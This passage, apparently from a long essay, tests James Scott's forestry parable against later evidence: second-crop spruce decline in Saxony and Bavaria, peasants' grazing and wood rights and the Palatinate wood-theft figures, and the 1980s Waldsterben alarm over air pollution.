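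Some Saxon spruce undoubtedly grew badly, but it's less clear how much the stagnation in Wiedemann's title reduced the stands' final yield. Foresters usually grade a long-rotation crop early in its life and use the grade to predict its final yield. FAO notes that the prediction can easily be wrong if the crop's growth was held back in its first years. A forester who grades a stunted 30-year-old stand by its height will put it in a low class, but the stand may partly catch up over the next half-century.

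### What could have slowed the second crop

Plochmann blamed a nutrient cycle that had slowed almost to a halt. According to Fleck (2019), 95 percent of the nitrogen beneath trees is in organic molecules. Microbes have to convert it into ammonium or nitrate before roots can take it up, so a forest can run short of nitrogen even when the soil holds plenty. Spruce needles rot slowly, and on acid ground they can build up into a dense mat called raw humus, which also keeps air out of the soil.

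The trees contribute to this by moving nutrients out of old needles before they drop them. *On the sustainable productivity of planted forests* (Powers, 1999) reports that ponderosa pines in Californian plantations with closed canopies took back roughly 60 percent of the nitrogen in their needles and about 80 percent of the phosphorus. The remaining nitrogen is in compounds that are hard for microbes to break down. Once a plantation's crowns have closed, this internal recycling covers between half and two-thirds of its yearly needs for nitrogen and phosphorus, so the plantation depends less on the soil than a young one does. If raw humus was the cause in Saxony, the damage should have been worst in the first decades after replanting, which would fit stagnating young stands.

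This is mainly an effect of growing conifers on acid ground. Mlinšek pointed out that an even-aged stand of beech or oak is also a monoculture, and it drops a different kind of litter. Adding beech to spruce would change the litter, but adding pine probably wouldn't help much. Monoculture matters here because no other species is present to make up for the poor litter of the chosen one.

Scott's explanation is that the first spruce crop used up fertility that the old mixed forest had built up. Every harvest removes some nutrients with the wood, but this would also happen in a mixed forest if loggers took as much from it. Harvesting also doesn't seem to have left German forest soils barren. According to Reif (2014), analyses of leaves and needles show a small but adequate supply of nutrients even in the most acid forest soils. Some German states spread lime to counter acidity, but Bavaria,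 Brandenburg and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania do so little or not at all, and their trees are no less vigorous. These findings make permanent exhaustion unlikely, but they can't rule out a shortage in the 1920s, because they come from a period when extra nitrogen was entering the soil from the air.

Evans thinks much of the trouble in Saxony arose because foresters planted spruce on unsuitable sites. Saxony wasn't unusual in this. Graebner, in *Dickenwachstum und Stockfäule*, describes how foresters introduced pine across wide stretches of north-western Germany and turned large areas of typical broadleaf country into conifer forest. Evans's explanation fits the altitudes in Wiedemann's title, but it doesn't account for the parable's good first crop and poor second, because spruce on an unsuitable site should grow badly from the start.

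At least two explanations could fill the gap. The first crop may have drawn partly on what the broadleaves left behind. In that case Evans and Scott are describing the same process, and it would be confined to the wrong sites. Or foresters may have planted the most suitable ground first and the marginal ground later. The average newer stand would then be worse than the average older one even if no piece of land had declined. Only measurements of successive crops on the same ground can distinguish the two explanations.

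Dry years could produce a false decline in much the same way. Pretzsch, Ammer and colleagues (2020), in *Zuwachsniveau, Zuwachstrend und episodische Zuwachseinbrüche*, used tree rings to reconstruct growth in German stands from 1997 to 2017. In the worst drought year, growth in spruce stands was about a third below its long-term trend. Drought would slow both a first and a second crop if they were growing at the same time, but someone comparing a crop from the 1840s with its replacement in the 1920s is also comparing the weather of two periods.

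Insect damage is the most plausible way that monoculture itself could reduce growth. Insects that specialize in spruce find more food in a pure stand, and when they strip the needles, the trees grow less because wood production closely follows leaf area. This could explain why a monoculture grows worse than a mixed forest. But a first pure crop offers insects the same food as a second, so they would explain a decline from one crop to the next only if their numbers built up over time.

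Smoke damaged both pure and mixed forests. Bemmann (2012) describes forest damage from air pollution as an economic concern by the late nineteenth century, long before it caused national alarm. Second crops of spruce grew up as German industry expanded, so air pollution could have caused some of the poor growth that seemed to come from exhausted soil.

Litter raking fits Scott's story least well of the causes, because it had nothing to do with how many species the forester planted. Farmers raked leaves and needles off the forest floor, used them as bedding for their animals, and later spread the soiled bedding on their fields. This moved nutrients from the forest to the farm before microbes could release them to the trees. Powers found that trees recover little calcium from their needles before shedding them, so calcium was especially vulnerable to raking.

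Raw humus forms when too much dead material stays on the ground without decaying, while litter raking leaves too little there. Both can leave trees short of nitrogen, so a forester who measured only height couldn't tell which was responsible. But they can hardly both have been severe on the same ground at the same time, so it's worth checking whether local farmers had raked a poor stand before blaming raw humus.

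### What later measurements found

According to FAO, investigations after the 1920s did not confirm an extensive problem in Germany. Evans mentions reports of localized declines in Denmark, the Netherlands and the Landes region of France, but does not consider their extent or size alarming. Evans also wrote the FAO review, so the two reviews count as one expert's reading of the literature. Powers separately reached a similar conclusion. He found that obvious declines in planted forests were rare and attributed them to poor soil management. He expected the controversy to continue until someone conclusively demonstrated sustained productivity.

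The most direct German evidence comes from southern Bavaria, where foresters set up spruce trials more than a century ago. Röhle (1997), in *Änderung von Bonität und Ertragsniveau in südbayerischen Fichtenbeständen*, analysed 27 plots, some with measurements up to 1990. He also found two sites where researchers had measured two successive spruce crops.

| Site and year of measurement | Age | Trees per hectare | Mean height (m) | Basal area (m² per hectare) | Volume (m³ per hectare) |
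|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sachsenried, 1882 | 33 | 7,428 | 10.6 | 43.3 | 180 |
| Sachsenried, 1992 | 29 | 4,708 | 12.5 | 59.5 | 339 |
| Kaufbeuren, 1882 | 32 | 4,232 | 14.0 | 54.8 | 356 |
| Kaufbeuren, 1993 | 25 | 3,175 | 14.7 | 48.3 | 341 |

At Sachsenried the later crop held nearly twice the volume of the earlier one, although it was four years younger. At Kaufbeuren the later crop had almost matched the earlier one when it was seven years younger. A forester relying on Plochmann's figure would have expected less wood in both places.

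The Sachsenried volumes exaggerate the difference, though. They count only wood at least 7 cm thick, and the average trunk in the crowded 1882 stand was just 8.6 cm across, so much of its wood was too thin to count. Basal area multiplied by mean height is a rough substitute for total trunk volume, and by that measure the later crop was about 60 percent ahead. Röhle accepts that wider spacing made the individual trees thicker but doesn't think it explains the whole gap. Height, which determines the site class, rose less. The tallest trees at Sachsenried reached 14.5 m at 29 years, compared with 13.8 m at 33 years in the earlier crop.

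These are only two sites, both good ones, and the later crops were only 25 and 29 years old, roughly a quarter of the way through a typical rotation. The results show that a replanted spruce crop can start much better than the one before it, but not how it will grow over the rest of the rotation or what happened on poor ground in Saxony.

Röhle's older stands provide a longer record. From 1880 to about 1950, their yearly height growth stayed within 25 percent of the standard yield table. It then rose above the table, reaching 129 to 314 percent of the listed rate by 1990. The highest figure came from a 143-year-old stand whose tallest trees were growing 14 cm a year when the table's figure was 4.5 cm. Röhle estimated that stands like these had risen 2.2 to 2.7 site classes since 1920. A class in this table is one metre of height at age 100, much narrower than the classes in Plochmann's claim.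 Growth also sped up over time, and the gain in the 1980s was three to five times that of the 1920s.

Spruce growth also improved on poorer ground. According to Pretzsch and colleagues, Kenk and colleagues found in 1991 that spruce on poor and medium sites in Baden-Württemberg had gained up to 7 metres in height at age 100. Röhle, citing the same work, mentions a plot that gained 10 metres. A twelve-country survey edited by Heinrich Spiecker in 1996 also found faster growth across most of Europe. FAO considers such newer work less open to the old bias because the researchers laid out their sample plots systematically instead of choosing places where people had complained.

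The largest set of plots comes from Pretzsch and colleagues, who compare 202 long-term spruce experiments, begun in several European countries between 1848 and 2010, with a yield table published in 1936 and 1942 by Wiedemann, who also documented Saxony's failing spruce. Total wood production on these plots is well above what the table gives for even the best sites. However, fully stocked research plots are probably better than the average forest, and most of these results don't separate first crops from second ones.

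The wood has also become less dense, which offsets part of the gain in volume. On a subset of the German plots, density has fallen by 8 to 12 percent since 1900, and biomass growth has increased by 9 to 24 percentage points less than volume growth. Hartig's goal of a constant volume of wood would still appear to be met, even though a cubic metre now weighs less.

The tree-ring work covering 1997 to 2017 looks less favourable for spruce. Pretzsch and colleagues found that pure spruce was growing only 5 percent faster than a yield table from 1963, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. It was growing 39 percent faster than Wiedemann's older table. In the worst drought year, spruce growth fell 22 percent below the 1963 table but stayed 5 percent above Wiedemann's.

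These percentages don't test Plochmann's claim directly, because the researchers compared each stand with the table's figures for that stand's own height class. If a second crop had dropped two classes, they would have compared it with the lower class, and its growth could have looked normal. The comparison would have hidden a rise in class in the same way. The researchers also found no significant difference overall between pure and mixed stands, either in average growth or in the size of the drought losses. But this result pools several species, and only five of the sites had spruce, so it's a weak test of whether spruce monoculture reduces growth.

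### Could better conditions hide a decline?

Someone who believes in second-crop decline can reasonably reply that the later crops had better growing conditions: carbon dioxide rose, the growing season lengthened, traffic, industry and farming added nitrogen, and people stopped raking litter. If the soil got worse while these other conditions improved, the trees could have grown faster than before but still more slowly than they would have on undamaged soil.

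The arithmetic is simple. Let *e* be the share by which better conditions raise growth, and *d* the share by which a previous spruce crop lowers it. Then

growth of the later crop / growth of the earlier crop = (1 + *e*) × (1 − *d*)

With a decline of 25 percent, the two crops grow equally well if *e* is one-third. If conditions had raised growth by half, the later crop would be 12.5 percent ahead, and a forester who looked only at the total would not notice the decline.

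Conditions certainly improved a lot. Röhle's 143-year-old trees began growing faster without being replanted, so the number of crops can't have been the reason. Evans reports nitrogen inputs of up to 30 kg per hectare a year at Rothamsted, an English farm research station, with most of the man-made part arriving in rain. Nitrogen is particularly relevant because raw humus locks it up. If that caused the Saxon decline, pollution may have been accidentally fertilizing the affected stands, and the decline could return as the air gets cleaner.

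If litter raking had impoverished the soil, then ending it removed the cause of the poor growth, and the recovery is not masking a decline. People who list the end of raking with nitrogen and carbon dioxide as something that masks a decline are assuming that spruce did the damage.

There is also a limit to how much hidden decline is plausible. At Sachsenried the later crop was about 60 percent ahead on the rough measure of total volume. If that figure hides a loss of 25 percent, better conditions, wider spacing and improved planting stock must together have more than doubled growth. That isn't impossible for a young stand on good soil, but a larger supposed decline would require an even larger gain from those three factors.

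The cleanest test would compare first and second crops of the same age, in the same year, on similar ground, so that both got the same rain, nitrogen and carbon dioxide. Comparing one crop with its successor on the same site, as Röhle did, keeps the ground the same but doesn't control for a century of other changes. The same-year comparison requires the two sites to have been equally good before anyone planted spruce, which is hard to establish a century later because foresters didn't allocate land at random.

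The early and late evidence are probably biased in opposite directions. In the 1920s researchers studied places where the trees looked sick, on ground that may have suffered from smoke and raking, so any harm from monoculture would have looked larger than it was. After 1950 they measured trees that were getting unintended fertilizer and a longer growing season, which would have made the same harm look smaller. The later figures show no widespread decline. This doesn't prove that spruce leaves the soil unharmed, but it does count against the parable as Scott tells it, because he describes timber production that actually fell.

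Significant areas of replanted spruce were growing badly in the middle and lower parts of the Saxon state forests in the 1920s. Plochmann's figure of 20 to 30 percent may well be fair for such ground in the first half of the twentieth century. The evidence doesn't support applying that figure to German spruce in general. Nor does it show that monoculture was the cause, since unsuitable sites, smoke and raking can explain much of the poor growth. From about 1950 until the heavy losses that began in 2018, the measured stands mostly grew faster than the old tables predicted. We don't know whether they would have grown even faster after a mixed forest.

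## What did the timber forest leave out, and who lost by it?

Timber yield figures leave out whether villagers could still graze cows under the trees or take firewood home. The loss of grazing and firewood set villagers against foresters in the nineteenth century, and villagers would have suffered it even if every later crop of spruce had grown perfectly.

### The woods before the foresters

Farmers had used German woods as extra farmland for centuries. Grewe (2011), in *Woodlands*, describes cattle, horses, goats and sheep foraging among the trees and pigs feeding on acorns and beechnuts. People cut grass and foliage for winter fodder and carried fallen leaves to their fields as fertilizer. In some places they burned patches of forest floor and grew crops in the ash for a while. In many regions these uses were almost more important to country people than the wood.

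Much of this woodland was "low forest", where animals grazed among trees that people coppiced for firewood and charcoal. Village customs, wood courts and local hierarchies governed who could take what, according to Farmer's (2013) review of Joachim Radkau's *Wood: A History*. In the Spessart, a range of hills east of Frankfurt, people paid to feed their pigs in the forest. LWF Wissen's *Fässer, Braut und Schinkenspeck* reports that until the eighteenth century these fees brought the electors of Mainz more money than wood sales did. Scott's account of a ruler who sees only timber revenue doesn't fit the Spessart very well.

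Richard Hölzl's history of Bavarian forest reform, *Umkämpfte Wälder* (Hölzl, 2010), describes how the reformers saw the woods as neglected and desolate, broken up by meadows, clearings and stunted trees. Their descriptions are weak evidence of ruin, because a meadow that reformers counted as a defect could be useful grazing for people who kept cows. Some woods really were in a bad state, though, especially near saltworks, glassworks and smelters. Others were still so remote in 1809 that a resident of the Bavarian Forest, on the Bohemian border, wrote to a friend that bears lived there.

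### Was the wood really running out?

Radkau argued that the authorities complained of wood shortage in order to restrict how people used the woods and to discipline their subjects. From the early 1990s, forest historians replied that the complaints reflected real shortages, which existed before governments began managing forests. Schenk (2006) traces this dispute in *Wood shortage in the 18th century*. By 1996, in *Wood and Forestry in German History*, Radkau treated the meaning of the reformers' "wood famine" alarms as an open question.

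There is good evidence that the complaints served rulers' interests. Hundreds of woodland regulations appeared in central Europe in the sixteenth century, and Grewe thinks their complaints about deforestation were primarily a way to establish the ruler's control. In many territories, fines for forest offences brought in more money than wood sales did. High prices don't prove that the trees were disappearing, because a few sellers often controlled the local market. The encyclopedia entry *Forests and Woodlands* points out that a complaint about one kind of wood doesn't prove it either. A shipbuilder could be short of tall oak in a district with plenty of firewood.

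The shortages may still have been real, since an official can exaggerate a real problem. Kuester (2013), in *Contemporary research in forest history in Germany*, considers general or regional shortages quite possible. Later regional studies moved the debate away from a single yes-or-no answer. Reidegeld, in *Nachhaltige Forstwirtschaft und Holzsparkunst* (2014), concludes from the debate that Germany had no general shortage but did have local and temporary ones, mostly around large towns, transport routes and early industrial sites. Shortages seem to have been worse in the eighteenth century than in earlier periods.

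People without money or rights could also be desperately short of wood while living next to a forest. Farmer explains that Radkau calls the wood famine an institutional crisis for this sort of reason. Anyone who says wood was scarce in 1780 therefore has to specify which wood, where, and for whom. Scientific forestry could relieve a shortage of building timber while worsening a cottager's shortage of firewood.

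### The peasants of Blachendorf

Hölzl opens with a case from the Bavarian Forest, where Franz von Baader, a philosopher and senior mining official, applied to open a glassworks in 1803. His process replaced much of the potash in glassmaking with Glauber's salt and promised to halve the wood needed. He wanted to buy two state forests to supply the works. He said that cattle and ash-burners had devastated them and that he would manage them sustainably. The government approved the sale in January 1805, on condition that officials first survey the land and establish what claims local people had.

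The peasants of Blachendorf had held a hereditary right to graze cattle in one of the forests since 1665. Baader assumed that a few farmers would be easy to compensate, but they refused every settlement. The local court and forest officials supported them, reporting that the village could not stay prosperous without the pasture. In 1807 the king ruled that the state could not sell the forest as long as the peasants refused to settle. In 1812 he sold it to Baader anyway, at a reduced price and still subject to the grazing right. Baader never paid, and in 1816 the ministry learned that he had pledged both forests to a creditor in Nuremberg. It ordered the Blachendorf forest back into state ownership. Officials had already reported that he was making glass in the ordinary way, without Glauber's salt, and using the forest's wood without permission.

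Hölzl uses cases like this to argue that the timber forest came about through negotiation. Villagers sued, petitioned and evaded the rules, and forced large changes in the reformers' programme. Walter (2011), reviewing *Umkämpfte Wälder*, adds that the peasants were defending a forest with many purposes, and that their ideas about keeping it in balance were more complex than officials acknowledged. Grewe's review of the same book accepts that rights-holders in the Bavarian Forest held their own. In the Spessart, though, the forest authority nearly always won, even when villagers hired lawyers and used the foresters' own arguments against them.

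The difference may have a lot to do with legal title. Blachendorf had a right that a court would recognize, so the state had to respect it or buy it out. Many people had no such right. Grewe notes that most communities reserved forest rights for full citizens or members of a cooperative and tried to keep newcomers out, so the old system was unequal too. A cottager who had gathered wood for years because nobody objected had no legal right to sell when the foresters arrived.

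### Wood theft in the Palatinate

The Palatinate, a Bavarian territory west of the Rhine, shows what happened to poorer people. An anonymous forest official there published *Das Proletariat und die Waldungen, mit besonderer Berücksichtigung der bayerischen Rhein-Pfalz* (1851), which gives the number of forest offences on record:

| Year | Recorded offences |
|---|---|
| 1821–22 | 37,500 |
| 1829–30 | 99,500 |
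| 1844–45 | 115,774 |
| 1846–47 | 185,562 |
| 1847–48 | 107,637 |
| 1849–50 | 113,088 |

The figures cover every kind of offence, including taking leaves or grass, and they don't show how many people the courts convicted. The official attributed the drop after 1847 to the revolution, which had paralysed the forest guards, and believed the real number of offences was higher than ever. He thought that at least as many offenders escaped notice every year as were recorded, and that guards overlooked many small offences out of pity.

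Recorded offences rose fivefold, but the amount people took may not have risen as much. Bavaria issued new forest penal laws for the region in 1822, 1831 and 1846, and a stricter law or a larger forest service can raise the count by itself. Offences also peaked in a year when food was very expensive. Still, none of the new laws reduced offences as the government had hoped.

The official had little sympathy for most offenders. He blamed irreligion first and complained at length about drink and idleness, which makes his remarks about prices more convincing. He blamed high firewood prices for the growing number of people who stole wood to sell. The forest administration set its price list from the average auction results of the previous three years and started the next auctions at those prices. Bidders had to go above them, which raised the next average. Small farmers and craftsmen could no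 longer compete with dealers, so they stole, and the fines and prison terms made them even poorer.

People sold stolen wood openly. A handsledge load fetched between 30 and 90 kreuzer, and the buyers included clergymen, schoolteachers and officials. When the head of the regional government visited the prisons, many forest offenders told him that they would have to steal again after their release because they couldn't afford fuel. He proposed that the state and the villages give the poor as much wood as they had been stealing. He expected this to cost less than the damage from theft, and he wrote that a forest administration should not seek the highest possible revenue until it had met everyone's basic needs.

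The conflict extended well beyond Bavaria. In 1841 the provincial assembly of the Prussian Rhineland debated a wood theft law that made even gathering dead wood a crime, and Karl Marx attacked it in a series of newspaper articles in 1842. Lang and Pye (2000), in *Blinded by science*, an article critical of industrial plantations, report that the penalties included up to two years' hard labour in the forest. They also connect the protests to the choice of species, because young conifer plantations contained little dead wood, and replacing a beech wood with spruce took away fuel even where gathering remained legal. Peasants in Württemberg protested against such conversions, and in April 1848 farmers near Aachen destroyed spruce plantations.

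### What happened to plants and animals

Nobody counted the beetles and fungi in German woods in 1780, so historians can't calculate how many species the timber forest eliminated. The change in the trees is much clearer. Lang and Pye report that the proportions of broadleaved and coniferous forest in Germany reversed over two centuries, and that Norway spruce and Scots pine made up two-thirds of the tree cover by 2000. Hölzl and Oosthoek explain that mixed broadleaved forest dominated south of the Scandinavian conifer belt before people cleared the land.

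Lang and Pye say that clearing underbrush and dead trees also reduced the variety of insects, birds and mammals. They give no counts, but the claim is very plausible for species that live in dead wood.

People had shaped the older forest too. Grewe attributes much of its variety to farming, as people grazed, cut and burned different patches in different ways. Ending those uses and closing the gaps would have destroyed the habitat of sun-loving plants even if the foresters had planted only oak. Some of the lost diversity had depended on the villagers whom the reformers accused of ruining the forest.

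### The foresters' case

The Palatinate official also complained that people stripped the bark from standing pines and oaks up to the height of a man, cut the tops off young birches to make brooms, and ringed healthy trees so that they would dry out. He considered the theft of leaf litter worst of all. He said the state already handed out as much as the woods could stand, but even prosperous farmers sold their straw and took leaves from the forest to replace it. The damage was moving deeper into the forest as the woods nearest the villages gave out. He also spoke for people not yet born, since a wood that villagers ruined in a few years could take several generations to restore.

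Foresters could also point to results. Forest cover stopped shrinking and began to recover earlier in the German states than in Britain or the Netherlands, according to Hölzl and Oosthoek. Dieterich's figures show that timber stock per hectare also rose in the state forests of Saxony and Baden. Regulated felling probably helped, because it limited how much was cut in the forests where stocks grew.

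Scientific forestry owed part of its success to industrialization and imports. Grewe finds that foresters often managed to enforce the new rules only after industrialization had given people alternatives. Coal replaced firewood, artificial fertilizer partly replaced forest litter, and many of the rural poor left for the cities or America. Illegal felling and protest then declined sharply. From the 1860s Germany also met part of its demand for wood with imports, mainly from the Baltic, which moved some of the felling to other countries' forests.

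### Mistakes and conflicts of interest

Critics of scientific forestry often do not distinguish between three kinds of failure that need different evidence. Foresters can miss their goal by getting less timber than they planned. Their plan can backfire by causing damage it ignores, which later reduces the timber, as in Scott's account of spoiled soil. They can also harm people or species whose interests were never part of the goal, and this harm may never affect the timber.

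The growth records don't show that scientific forestry missed its timber goal across Germany, though some Saxon stands fell short. Some evidence from the Palatinate suggests that the reform backfired for a reason unrelated to soil, because high prices and restricted access pushed people into theft, which damaged the trees. But villagers had been raking and cutting long before the reform, so only part of that damage can be attributed to it. The losses that the timber model left out are much better documented, in court cases, petitions and tens of thousands of recorded offences a year.

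Officials who understand the forest perfectly can still cause losses that they don't count. Suppose the litter from a hectare is worth 3 gulden a year to a farmer, and removing it costs the treasury 2 gulden in lost timber growth. If the treasury bans the removal of litter, it gains 2 gulden and the farmer loses 3. Together they are 1 gulden worse off, even though the treasury has judged its own interest correctly. The farmer could offer to buy the litter, but would need cash to do so.

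Officials often knew what they were excluding, and they would have learned nothing they needed from a more accurate yield table. They dismissed grazing and litter collection as *Nebennutzungen*, or "peripheral uses". Blachendorf's local officials explained to the government why the village needed its pasture. The Palatinate official described families in the winter of 1849–50 who had eaten their potatoes and kept a fire going day and night because their bedding was too thin.

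French foresters admired tall timber forest as much as German ones did, Grewe says, but coppice and mixed systems survived in France because governments there had to take rural interests into account. French villagers had more political influence than German villagers did.

Some of the exclusion rested on bad judgement. Anyone who expected tougher penalties to stop people stealing fuel in winter was wrong. For wildlife, it is harder to tell ignorance from indifference. Foresters in 1800 couldn't have known most of what lived in a rotting trunk, and they might have removed it even if they had.

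## Was Waldsterben caused by monoculture?

Scott says that the term *Waldsterben* entered German to describe the worst cases of failing spruce. He puts this directly after Plochmann's figures on second-crop decline, so a reader will naturally take it as a forester's term for exhausted plantations. Some later writers make the link explicit. *We Need To Rewild The Internet*, Farrell and Berjon's essay about concentrated power in the internet industry, says that people coined the word for the result of replanting with a single species.

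The claim that monoculture caused Waldsterben is wrong. Germans had been using the word since at least 1922 for several kinds of forest damage, and it became famous in 1981 as the name for a nationwide die-off that scientists blamed on air pollution.

### The word before 1981

In *„Lamettasyndrom“ und „Säuresteppe“*, a dissertation on how forest scientists handled the alarm, Schäfer (2012) found the word *Waldsterben* in a 1922 report about Switzerland. In 1930 a writer used it for woods in the Ruhr that mining and smoke had damaged. After the Second World War it referred to heavy felling by the occupying powers and to outbreaks of bark beetle. In 1978 a journalist called *Waldsterben* the nightmare of foresters and listed the dangers as storm, snow, frost, fire, smoke and exhaust fumes.

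Foresters also had similar words for single species. *Tannensterben*, the dying of silver fir, dates from 1906, and equivalents for oak and spruce followed in 1914 and 1916. A standard textbook of 1944 used such names for diseases that seemed to have several causes at once, none of them clear. The ending *-sterben* didn't necessarily mean that the species was about to disappear.

Damage from chimneys was called *Rauchschaden*, or smoke damage, and a small group of specialists had studied it for over a century. Bemmann starts his history of the German debate about it in 1893. According to a 1908 biography quoted on LON-CAPA, an online teaching platform, the botanist Anton Kerner von Marilaun told the Austrian emperor that conifers thrived in the botanical garden because its position protected them from city smoke, which brought sulphurous acid and acted on them like poison.

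The usage closest to Scott's dates from the 1960s and 1970s, when some foresters, journalists and novelists wrote of "dying forests" while complaining about *Verfichtung*, the spread of spruce, and about the rationalization of forestry. But this was one complaint among many, and it isn't how the word *Waldsterben* became widely known.

In May 1981 the *Frankfurter Rundschau* applied *Waldsterben* to the whole country, apparently for the first time. In November Der Spiegel, the country's best-known news magazine, began a three-part series on the subject. *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* (1981) blamed "sulfurous precipitation" and reported experts' warnings of a time bomb in the forests. By the 1983 election every party had put the subject on its agenda, according to the Goethe-Institut's *The History of the German Forest*. A poll that year found that 99 percent of respondents knew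 the word *Waldsterben*.

### Why scientists expected forests to die

The alarm started with Bernhard Ulrich, a forest scientist at Göttingen, who first warned of large-scale forest death in 1979. He had worked on a project in the Solling, a range of low hills in southern Lower Saxony, where researchers measured the flow of energy and nutrients through beech woods, spruce plantations, a meadow and a field. At first nobody on the project thought air pollution especially important. Ulrich based his forecast on the project's chemical budgets, and only later interpreted things he saw in the woods as symptoms.

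His hypothesis ran as follows. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from chimneys and exhausts turn into sulphuric and nitric acid, which reach the forest floor in rain, fog and dust. In the soil, the acid displaces calcium and magnesium from the surfaces of clay and humus, and water washes them away. While enough of these nutrients remain, they neutralize the acid. When they run low and the soil falls below a pH of roughly 4.2, the acid starts to dissolve aluminium instead. In simplified form:

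Al(OH)₃ + 3 H⁺ → Al³⁺ + 3 H₂O

Dissolved aluminium can injure fine roots and make it harder for them to take up the remaining calcium and magnesium. Warm years make this worse, because soil microbes then produce nitric acid faster than the trees absorb nitrogen. A tree with damaged roots is also less likely to survive a drought, which is why Ulrich was so worried about the next hot summer.

In this hypothesis, the damage depends on how much acid has built up in the soil over decades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a soil can neutralize 100 units of acid before aluminium dissolves, and that weathering rock restores 1 unit of this reserve a year. If 5 units of acid arrive each year, the reserve shrinks by 4 units a year and lasts 25 years. If emissions fall by 80 percent after 20 years, only 1 unit arrives each year and weathering offsets it. The reserve then stays at 20 units without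 recovering, whereas it would already have been gone if the cut had come five years later.

Other scientists thought the damage came mainly through the needles. Sulphur dioxide enters them directly and can kill them at high concentrations, mostly near large emitters. Ozone forms in sunlight from nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons, often far from the source of those gases, so it could explain sick trees in mountains where the air seemed clean. Magnesium deficiency explained one kind of yellowing on poor soils, where trees moved the little magnesium they had from old needles to new ones. This explanation fitted Ulrich's chemistry, since acid washes magnesium out of the soil, but it didn't require poisoned roots. Foresters could treat the deficiency with fertilizer.

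Peter Schütt, a Munich forest botanist who had made his name studying the dying firs, described an acute disease, whereas Ulrich expected a gradual change that would end in an "acid steppe". Most researchers soon agreed on a "stress complex", in which several causes acted together in proportions that varied from place to place, with air pollution playing a decisive part. Schäfer points out that this allowed people with quite different theories to work together and present a united front. It also made the general claim hard to refute, because when one cause didn't fit a forest, another always could. In 1983 the Munich soil scientist Karl Eugen Rehfuess began to separate the damage into distinct types and suspected that some of it was long familiar. Many supposed symptoms turned out to be misreadings.

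### Predictions and crown surveys

In October 1981 Ulrich said that the first large forests would die within five years and could no longer be saved. Schütt said in 1983 that the German forest might be dead by the end of the decade. The same year Hansjochen Schröter, a forest scientist in Freiburg, predicted that every tree on Baden-Württemberg's permanent observation plots would be dead in five to ten years. In a representative survey in late 1985, 53 percent of respondents agreed that all forests would be dead by 2000 if things went on as they were.

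Official figures seemed to confirm fears that the forests were dying. In 1982 forest offices reported 562,000 hectares of damaged forest, according to a contemporary article in GHDI, a collection of German historical documents. This was 7.7 percent of the forest area. The share rose to 34 percent in 1983 and to more than half in 1984.

Much of that rise came from changes in method. From 1984, trained crews visited sample points across the country and judged by eye how many needles or leaves each tree was missing. They classed a crown as normal if it had lost up to 10 percent, slightly thinned at 11 to 25 percent, and clearly thinned above that. Baden-Württemberg had tried the new method alongside the old one in 1983, and its developers found that local foresters tended to treat light thinning as normal. Schäfer concludes that the 1984 survey officially counted as damage much of what foresters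 had considered normal.

| Year | Normal crown (%) | Slightly thinned (%) | Clearly thinned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44 | 33 | 23 |
| 1988 | 42 | 40 | 18 |
| 1991 | 32 | 38 | 30 |
| 2004 | 28 | 41 | 31 |
| 2007 | 30 | 45 | 25 |

Well over half of the alarming 56 percent figure for 1984 was slight thinning. The share of clearly thinned trees was almost the same in 2007 as in 1984. It peaked in 1991, a year after severe storms, and in 2004, a year after the 2003 drought. The figures before 1990 cover only West Germany, so the early and late years aren't strictly comparable.

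These surveys have serious weaknesses. Nobody had recorded how thin crowns were before the 1980s, so nobody knew what was normal. Crews could take the fullest tree nearby as their standard, which made every other tree look worse. When teams from different countries assessed the same trees, the Germans often judged them more harshly than their neighbours did, especially the French. Swiss researchers decided in the late 1990s that thinning below about 50 percent was not very informative. Even so, trees with very thin crowns do grow more slowly and die more often, so a rapid collapse over twenty years should have shown up in the surveys.

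Timber measurements don't show a collapse either. Kenk and colleagues found that spruce growth increased in Baden-Württemberg, and Pretzsch and colleagues note that this increase came shortly after the acid-rain years. By 2002 Germany had more forest than before and more standing wood than ever previously recorded.

### The forests that did die

Large areas of forest did die in the Ore Mountains, on the border between Saxony and Bohemia, close to large Czechoslovak power stations. The smoke-damage specialist Wentzel later described what visitors saw there on a scientific excursion in 1961 as a great *Waldsterben*. In 1986 the West German government's advisory council on forest damage still gave the Ore Mountains as its example of large-scale forest death, but saw no sign of the long-term loss of whole forests in West Germany.

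Scientists disagreed about whether the damage in the Ore Mountains counted as *Waldsterben*. Schütt treated it as ordinary smoke damage and reserved the term for the new, widespread condition in the West. Ulrich and Wentzel included the Ore Mountains in their theories. The choice affects how accurate the predictions look, because anyone who includes the Ore Mountains can say that forests died of air pollution, as the scientists warned. But those forests were already dying twenty years before the alarm, under far heavier pollution than most German woods received, so they are poor evidence for what was about to happen in the Black Forest.

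### Was the alarm exaggerated, or did it work?

Some people call Waldsterben a false alarm because scientists predicted that the forests would die, and they didn't. Sceptics such as the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg made this a standard example of environmental exaggeration. Some critics also accuse the scientists of being after research money. Schäfer finds no basis for that charge and thinks Ulrich and Schütt were sincerely worried, but he blames forest scientists for never withdrawing the alarm once it was clear that the catastrophe wasn't coming.

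Defenders reply that the forests were predicted to die unless emissions fell, and emissions did fall. In 1983, at the height of the alarm, the government passed a regulation that forced large power stations to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions. Before that, people had expected emissions to rise considerably. On this view, the forests survived because emissions fell, so their survival doesn't show that the alarm was false.

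This is a good defence of the long-range forecasts but not of the short-range ones. Ulrich's five years ended in 1986, and sulphur dioxide fell most steeply around 1988, when the transition period for older power stations ended. He had also said that the first large forests were already past saving, so later cuts in pollution should not have helped them. His theory also implied that acid already in the soil would stay there after the air improved. If West German soils had been as close to collapse as he thought, cleaner air should have come too late for many of them.

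Under the same theory, damage depends on decades of stored acid, so crowns should not be expected to recover quickly when sulphur pollution falls. Some sceptics take the lack of recovery in the surveys as proof that pollution never mattered, but the flat figures are compatible both with soils that were harmed and stabilized in time and with soils that were never in much danger.

Liming probably wasn't decisive for the country as a whole, since Reif points out that trees do just as well in the states that used little or none. The cuts in sulphur emissions are more likely to have prevented harm, particularly near power stations, because heavy sulphur dioxide pollution severely damaged forests in the Ore Mountains. It is impossible to say how much West German forest would have suffered the same damage without the cuts. Cutting emissions was reasonable despite this uncertainty, but there were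 no good grounds for announcing that whole forests had five years left.

### Did planting spruce make it worse?

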